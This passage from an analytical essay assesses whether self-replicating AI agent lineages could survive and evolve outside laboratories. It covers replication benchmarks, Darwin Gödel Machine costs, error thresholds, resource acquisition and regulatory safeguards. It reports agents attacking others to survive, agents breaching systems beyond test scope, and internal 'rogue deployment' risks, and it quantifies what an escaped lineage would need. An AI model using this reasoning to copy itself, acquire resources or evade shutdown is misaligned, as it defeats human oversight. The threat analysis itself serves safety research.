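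That result has several limits. Three of the larger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still complied every time. Judging by the percentages, each condition probably had six trials, so 33% would be two agents out of six. The instructions mentioned death and killing, which may have prompted the models to act out a familiar story. An agent that expected to die soon might also have concluded that it could not reach the treasure, so turning back need not mean that it valued its life above its task.

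In another test, two agents with little energy left stood next to each other in a world without food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, and in 16.7% after the researchers added one sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with either wording, and five of the eight models never attacked.

Masumori and Ikegami see the attacks as evidence of genuine survival instincts that models learn from human writing. That source is plausible, and Drexler proposed it too, but one sentence can largely switch the behaviour off, so the instinct is weak. Because the behaviour is so sensitive to wording, though, a small edit to the scaffold could make it common among an agent's descendants without the long evolution that Boudry expects.

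The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of agents' abilities than of their motives. In several security tests, agents reached real computer systems that the testers had not meant them to touch, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, so the skills being measured clearly worked outside the tests. But the agents were still pursuing their assigned tasks on computing power that someone else paid for, and an agent in that position has a use for another machine only while that machine helps with the task.

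## What a rogue lineage would have to supply for itself

An agent that left a benchmark-scored loop would take only its own files. In the laboratory, people and their programs supplied nearly every part of the loop except variation. A rogue lineage would undergo selection automatically, because copies that stop running leave no descendants. It would have to find or build the other parts, and some look much harder to replace than others.

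### Variation comes with the agent

An agent that can edit its own code in a test container can do so on any computer that runs its model. The hyperagents could also rewrite their own procedure for making changes, so almost all of their ability to modify themselves would carry over.

A rogue agent would not have the help that these agents received. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposed each change could read the benchmark's hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues also told the agents in their prompts that the software each project needed was already installed. They warned against code that loops forever, because it can leave an agent stuck, and a strict time limit ended any run that still froze. A rogue agent would have to diagnose its failures from less information, install its own software and notice without help that a copy had frozen.

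Which part of an agent changes also matters. Hintze tested this with very small language models that played a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. In one experiment, the models passed on their weights with small random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, and the working models' average score rose from 50% to only 57–60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out because the changes broke the code for copying. In another experiment, the random changes fell mostly on the part that played the game, and a single lineage reached a perfect score after 107 steps.

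The comparison is imperfect, since Hintze's program chose the best-scoring offspring at every step of the second experiment. But an agent that edits its scaffold and leaves its model frozen is more like the second case. A bad edit can't damage the model's programming ability, though it can break the tools the agent needs for its next edit.

### Selection costs nothing

A lineage needs no rule for choosing parents, and one of Hintze's experiments suggests that it may be better off without one. Hintze started with 100 small models that copied themselves badly, with only 5.5% of offspring being exact copies. Each model had the same computing budget, which it used first to train itself and then to produce offspring. The program running the experiment drew the next generation at random from all the offspring, without inspecting them. The population nearly collapsed early on, when only 7 to 12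 of its 100 models worked in each of three generations. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies.

In an earlier run, Hintze had picked parents by how efficiently they reproduced. A mutant that had nearly stopped training its offspring scored extremely well and took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population was extinct a generation later.

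This mistake cannot occur when selection is by survival in an open environment, because only descendants that work count, but it could occur if a lineage added its own selection rule.

### The model has to come from people

No lineage can currently produce its own large model. Hintze tried the least demanding method, in which a parent model generates text for a new model to learn from. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models in general use. After training on two billion words or word-pieces, the child's advantage over guessing on standard tests was about a third of its parent's. Training took two days on a rented data-centre processor, or three on a high-end consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a child with two thirds of its parent's knowledge would need at least 10 days, and that producing 100 of them on a single consumer card would take more than four years.

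Qwen3-0.6B was also far too weak to write its own copying program. The smallest model that managed this in Hintze's tests had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many.

A lineage would therefore copy a model that people had trained, or use one over the internet. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine used Claude and OpenAI's models through the providers' own services. A lineage that did this could lose its model whenever the provider closed the account. Providers can also block particular requests, as the provider's content filter did when Hintze asked Claude Opus 5.5 through its public interface to write a self-copying program.

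Openly published models have no such gatekeeper. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A lineage could therefore get a model for free, though not one as capable as the best closed models, and it would have to find the computers to run it.

A rogue lineage would probably also have to wait for people to publish better models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates three models, and none reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI has released stronger models since that July report. But even a model that could design a better successor would need the computing power to train it.

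A lineage that changed models could also lose some of the gains it had evolved. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent evolved with o3-mini, and its scaffold more than doubled that model's score. The same scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench transferred much better, so the loss would vary from case to case.

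### Computing power and money

The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and produced roughly 41 working agents, or about $540 each. Testing accounted for at least $14,000 of that. Without the tests, each edited child agent would have cost at most about $100, and each working one about $200, since only half the children worked.

Suppose a rogue agent costs $500 a month to run and earns $550 by doing jobs for customers. The $50 surplus would pay for a new working child every four months, and the child would then need customers of its own. Zhou and Freeman expect their hypothetical replicator to double every few days at best, but it would run on devices whose owners unknowingly paid for the electricity. How fast a lineage grows therefore depends heavily on whether it covers its own running costs. A lineage that didn't would grow faster, but every machine it used would have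 an owner with a reason to remove the agent.

Agents inside an AI company could avoid the problem for a while. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge.

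In this threat model, unlike one in which a lineage spreads across strangers' computers, the company would supply the model and the processors, so the agents would not have to earn anything. They would not need to evolve either. But the machines' administrators could switch them off as soon as they noticed them. METR's conclusion is therefore strong evidence that agents could start running unsupervised, and much weaker evidence that they could keep a population going.

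Tests of whether agents can obtain resources elsewhere have used simplified tasks. The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills needed for self-replication. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best on tasks that involved obtaining computing power and money. The institute still thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete the steps in sequence without being noticed.

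A second gap is that a test of whether an agent can get resources once ends when the agent succeeds. A lineage would have to get them every month, and its costs would rise as it grew.

Cheap devices would not fully solve the problem either. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers ran a small model across 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes in one experiment. Suppose an agent needed all 15 boxes at once and each had an independent 95% chance of staying available for a month. The chance that all 15 would stay available would be only about 46%. An agent that could replace lost boxes would do better, but it would have to put some of its effort into replacing them.

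### What tests of copying have measured

RepliBench also tests whether models can copy themselves, and the models of 2025 were weaker at this. The five best models in the third quarter of that year struggled to replicate onto new computers and to keep access to them.

Replication is difficult partly because errors compound across steps. If copying takes four stages and an agent succeeds at each 60% of the time, it completes all four in 13% of attempts. At 90% per stage, it completes them in 66%. This may be why Zhou and Freeman found small models that could do many of the separate steps but failed when they had to combine them. Compounding also means that a moderate improvement at each step can make full replication suddenly look feasible.

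Later results fit this pattern. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that openly available models copied themselves to deliberately vulnerable test servers, with one model succeeding in about a third of attempts, and that some copies made further copies. GLM-5.2 succeeded in Anthropic's simplified trials a few months later.

The Dispute Index also lists objections to the Anthropic trials. Critics argue that the trials do not show self-replication because the experiments were simplified and the controlling model ran elsewhere. The use of a remote model is the more serious objection for a lineage, because if every copy takes its decisions from one distant computer, switching off that computer stops them all. However, Zhou and Freeman found that a model with nine billion parameters could get a model running locally on eight of the nine types of hardware they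 tried. The objection therefore limits what the copying trials prove, but reliance on a remote model is probably not a lasting barrier.

A copy also has to last. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as self-replicating only if its copies persist and can be made in different computing environments. The researchers tested a range of open and closed models and found significant obstacles, among them keeping track of earlier events and making decisions when several agents were involved. A test that ends when the copy starts would miss both problems. These results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

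Sources disagree about whether models copy themselves unasked. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment as evidence that models have done so without explicit prompting, while the UK AI Security Institute knew of no evidence of spontaneous attempts when it wrote its report. This matters less than it seems for the growth of a lineage, because only the first member needs a reason to start copying. If its notes or prompts contain an instruction to copy, every later copy inherits that instruction.

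### Broken copies and the error threshold

When the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a broken child, it lost at most the cost of one edit and a ten-task test, about $160 in total. In a rogue lineage, a broken copy may instead take up a machine that a working copy could have used, or crash in a way that makes the machine's owner look for the cause.

Biologists use the term error threshold for the rate of copying errors above which a population can't keep a working version going. In the simplest case, if a share $q$ of copies works, each agent must make $1/q$ copies before it disappears just to keep the numbers steady. If 40% of copies are broken, that is about 1.7 copies. The experiments give a range of values for $q$:

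| Source of the copies | Share that works | Copies each agent must make to replace itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hintze's small models, copying their own program | 72% | 1.4 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 51.3% | 1.9 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine without an archive | 32.5% | 3.1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with the starting agent writing every change | 32.5% | 3.1 |

Small differences in $q$ can decide whether a lineage grows or dies out. Suppose that each agent makes two copies before owners remove it, and that the lineage starts with 100 agents. With $q$ at 51.3%, each agent leaves an average of 1.03 working copies, and after five generations the lineage has about 114 members. With $q$ at 32.5%, each leaves 0.65, and about 12 remain. Defenders could miss some agents and still end the lineage if they caught the others early enough to push the average number of working copies per agent below one, provided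 that none had learned to resist.

A working copy may also be worse than its parent, which makes the threshold stricter. A good version persists among its inferior descendants only if the share of its copies that are equally good, multiplied by the ratio of its copying speed to theirs, exceeds 1. If 30% of copies are as good as the parent, the parent's version must copy itself more than 3.3 times as fast as the inferior ones.

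Lineages could get around much of this by testing each copy before relying on it. An agent could carry a basic check like the Darwin Gödel Machine's and run it on the machine it already has. But the check would not show whether the copy will work on different hardware or still be running in a week.

### Why a lineage might stop changing

The easiest way to avoid broken copies is to stop editing them. Suppose each agent makes one copy every three days and nobody removes any. If every copy is exact and works, one agent becomes 1,024 in a month. If every copy is edited and 51.3% of them work, it becomes about 63. The edits would have to bring very large improvements to make up for that difference. If only one copy in ten is edited, it becomes about 800, so a lineage that kept most of its copies exact could keep evolving with only a modest loss in numbers.

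Selection doesn't guarantee that a lineage would find this balance. In Hintze's experiments with inherited weights, 12 of the 100 populations at the highest mutation rate stopped changing. In each, a chance change had disabled the line of code that altered the weights, and the unchanging models took over because mutation never broke their offspring. When Hintze tried to prevent this by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 populations in that trial died out.

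Variation may therefore be the part of the loop that a lineage starts with and then loses. An agent that understood what it was doing might keep editing itself on purpose, which the small models could not do. But in the short run, relatives that edited themselves less would outnumber it.

### The loss of the archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive let it recover from two dips in score. A lineage that stored no old versions could die out after a similar dip.

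A rogue lineage's chance of recovering from a harmful change depends on how harmful the change is. Suppose a change reduces the number of working copies each agent makes to 0.9 on average, and one copy in 100 has a second change that turns the loss into a gain. A line that starts with one such agent will average about ten agents in total before it dies out, so its chance of finding the second change is at most about 10%. If each agent makes only 0.5 working copies, the line will average about two agents, and the chance falls to about 2%. A loop with an archive could return to the same version and modify it 100 times, which would give it a 63% chance of finding the second change.

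The comparison overstates the problem in one respect, because an agent's coding score can drop without making it less able to survive. An agent that became slightly worse at fixing bugs in Django might keep running just as well as before.

Storing old versions would be easy, because a scaffold is mostly text and thousands of them would take up less space than one copy of a large model. The lineage would have to spread its archive over many machines, though, or a single loss could destroy it. It would also need a record of how each version performed to choose which one to go back to. Zhang and colleagues value their archive partly because it lets people trace every modification, and investigators who found a rogue agent with its archive could do the same.

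A large population might not need a store of earlier versions. As long as most copies are exact, the ancestral versions are still running somewhere and can produce new variants, unless something removes all of them at once.

### Whether a private test is worth its cost

Scoring is the one part a lineage could leave out. An internal evaluator could find improvements much faster than selection by survival would, but it would use resources that could go into copying.

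In the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing a child on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, while making one cost at most about $100. At those prices, a lineage could make at least four untested children for the cost of making and testing one, and two of the four would probably work. Testing on 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model cost only about $5. Whether a lineage could afford an evaluator therefore depends mainly on how hard the tasks are and which model attempts them.

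Testing would also slow the lineage's growth. Suppose computing power limits how fast an agent copies itself, and tests use a fifth of that power. A population that could have doubled every 3 days would double every 3.75 days, and its growth over 30 days would drop from 1,024-fold to 256-fold. The tests would make up for this only if they soon led to designs that copied themselves at least 25% faster.

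A narrow test could also harm a rogue lineage. Hintze's block-catching lineage was selected only on its game score. At the second step, a mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and it persisted because those resources did not affect the score. A second lineage, selected for accurate copying that used few resources, cut its resource use per copy more than 20,000-fold. A third carried 100 facts that were not under selection, and after 300 steps it could answer questions about only 84 of them. A rogue lineage that tested its members only on coding might get better at coding while its copies became more expensive to run.

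### Rana and Singh's five properties

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask of an AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their test has five properties, including autonomous replication and access to an environment, and it covers copying, variation and selection well. The eight-part account treats heredity as part of copying, but they are right to ask about it separately, because a copy that starts with an empty memory inherits nothing its parent learned.

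Their test leaves out whether the system could support itself, including who provides the model, whether the agent can pay for its computers, and how many of its copies work. This is a sensible choice for a regulator, since a system with all five properties could evolve for as long as somebody paid for it, and a regulator who waited until it could pay for itself would act too late. But the test cannot distinguish a population that would collapse without its owner from one that would not. For that, an assessor would also have to measure how many working copies an agent leaves when nobody helps it.

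Rana and Singh use *Continual Harness* (2026) as their example of why such assessments are urgent. The paper describes an agent that rewrites its prompts, skills and memory during one continuous run and can combine this with updates to the model itself. The system has strong variation and memory, but it again lacks replication: with only one agent running, there are no others to select among.

The proposed safeguards act on several parts of the loop at once. A ban on unsupervised self-deployment would limit copying. Independent logs of risky actions would make it harder for an agent to acquire resources unnoticed. Developers would also have to keep records of each agent's prompts, memory, tools and model changes. Humans would hold this archive and could use it to work out which version had escaped and what related versions could do. Developers would also have to run preplanned tests of whether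 an agent still accepts being shut down in unfamiliar conditions.

The table sets the eight parts of the loop beside the five properties.

| Part of the loop | Outside the laboratory | Main evidence | Closest property in the five-part test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Comes with the agent, though selection may switch it off | Agents already edit their own code; 12 of Hintze's populations stopped varying | Variation |
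| Parent selection | Free | Exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations without a scorer | Selection pressure |
| Model | The lineage must obtain one that people trained | Open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025 | None |
| Resources | The lineage must obtain them and keep them | Success above 60% on simplified replication tasks, but little evidence of lasting self-support | Access to an environment, in part |
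| Copying | The lineage must do it | Models have completed the whole sequence in simplified tests | Autonomous replication and heritable changes |
| Check that the copy works | The lineage must do it or pay for the failures | 51.3% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children worked, so each agent would need 1.9 copies to replace itself | None |
| Archive | Optional, and cheap to store | Without one, the Darwin Gödel Machine rose only from 20.0% to 23.0% | Heritable changes, in part |
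| Scoring | Optional, and sometimes expensive | A 60-task test cost between $5 and $350 | Selection pressure, if the lineage uses the scores |
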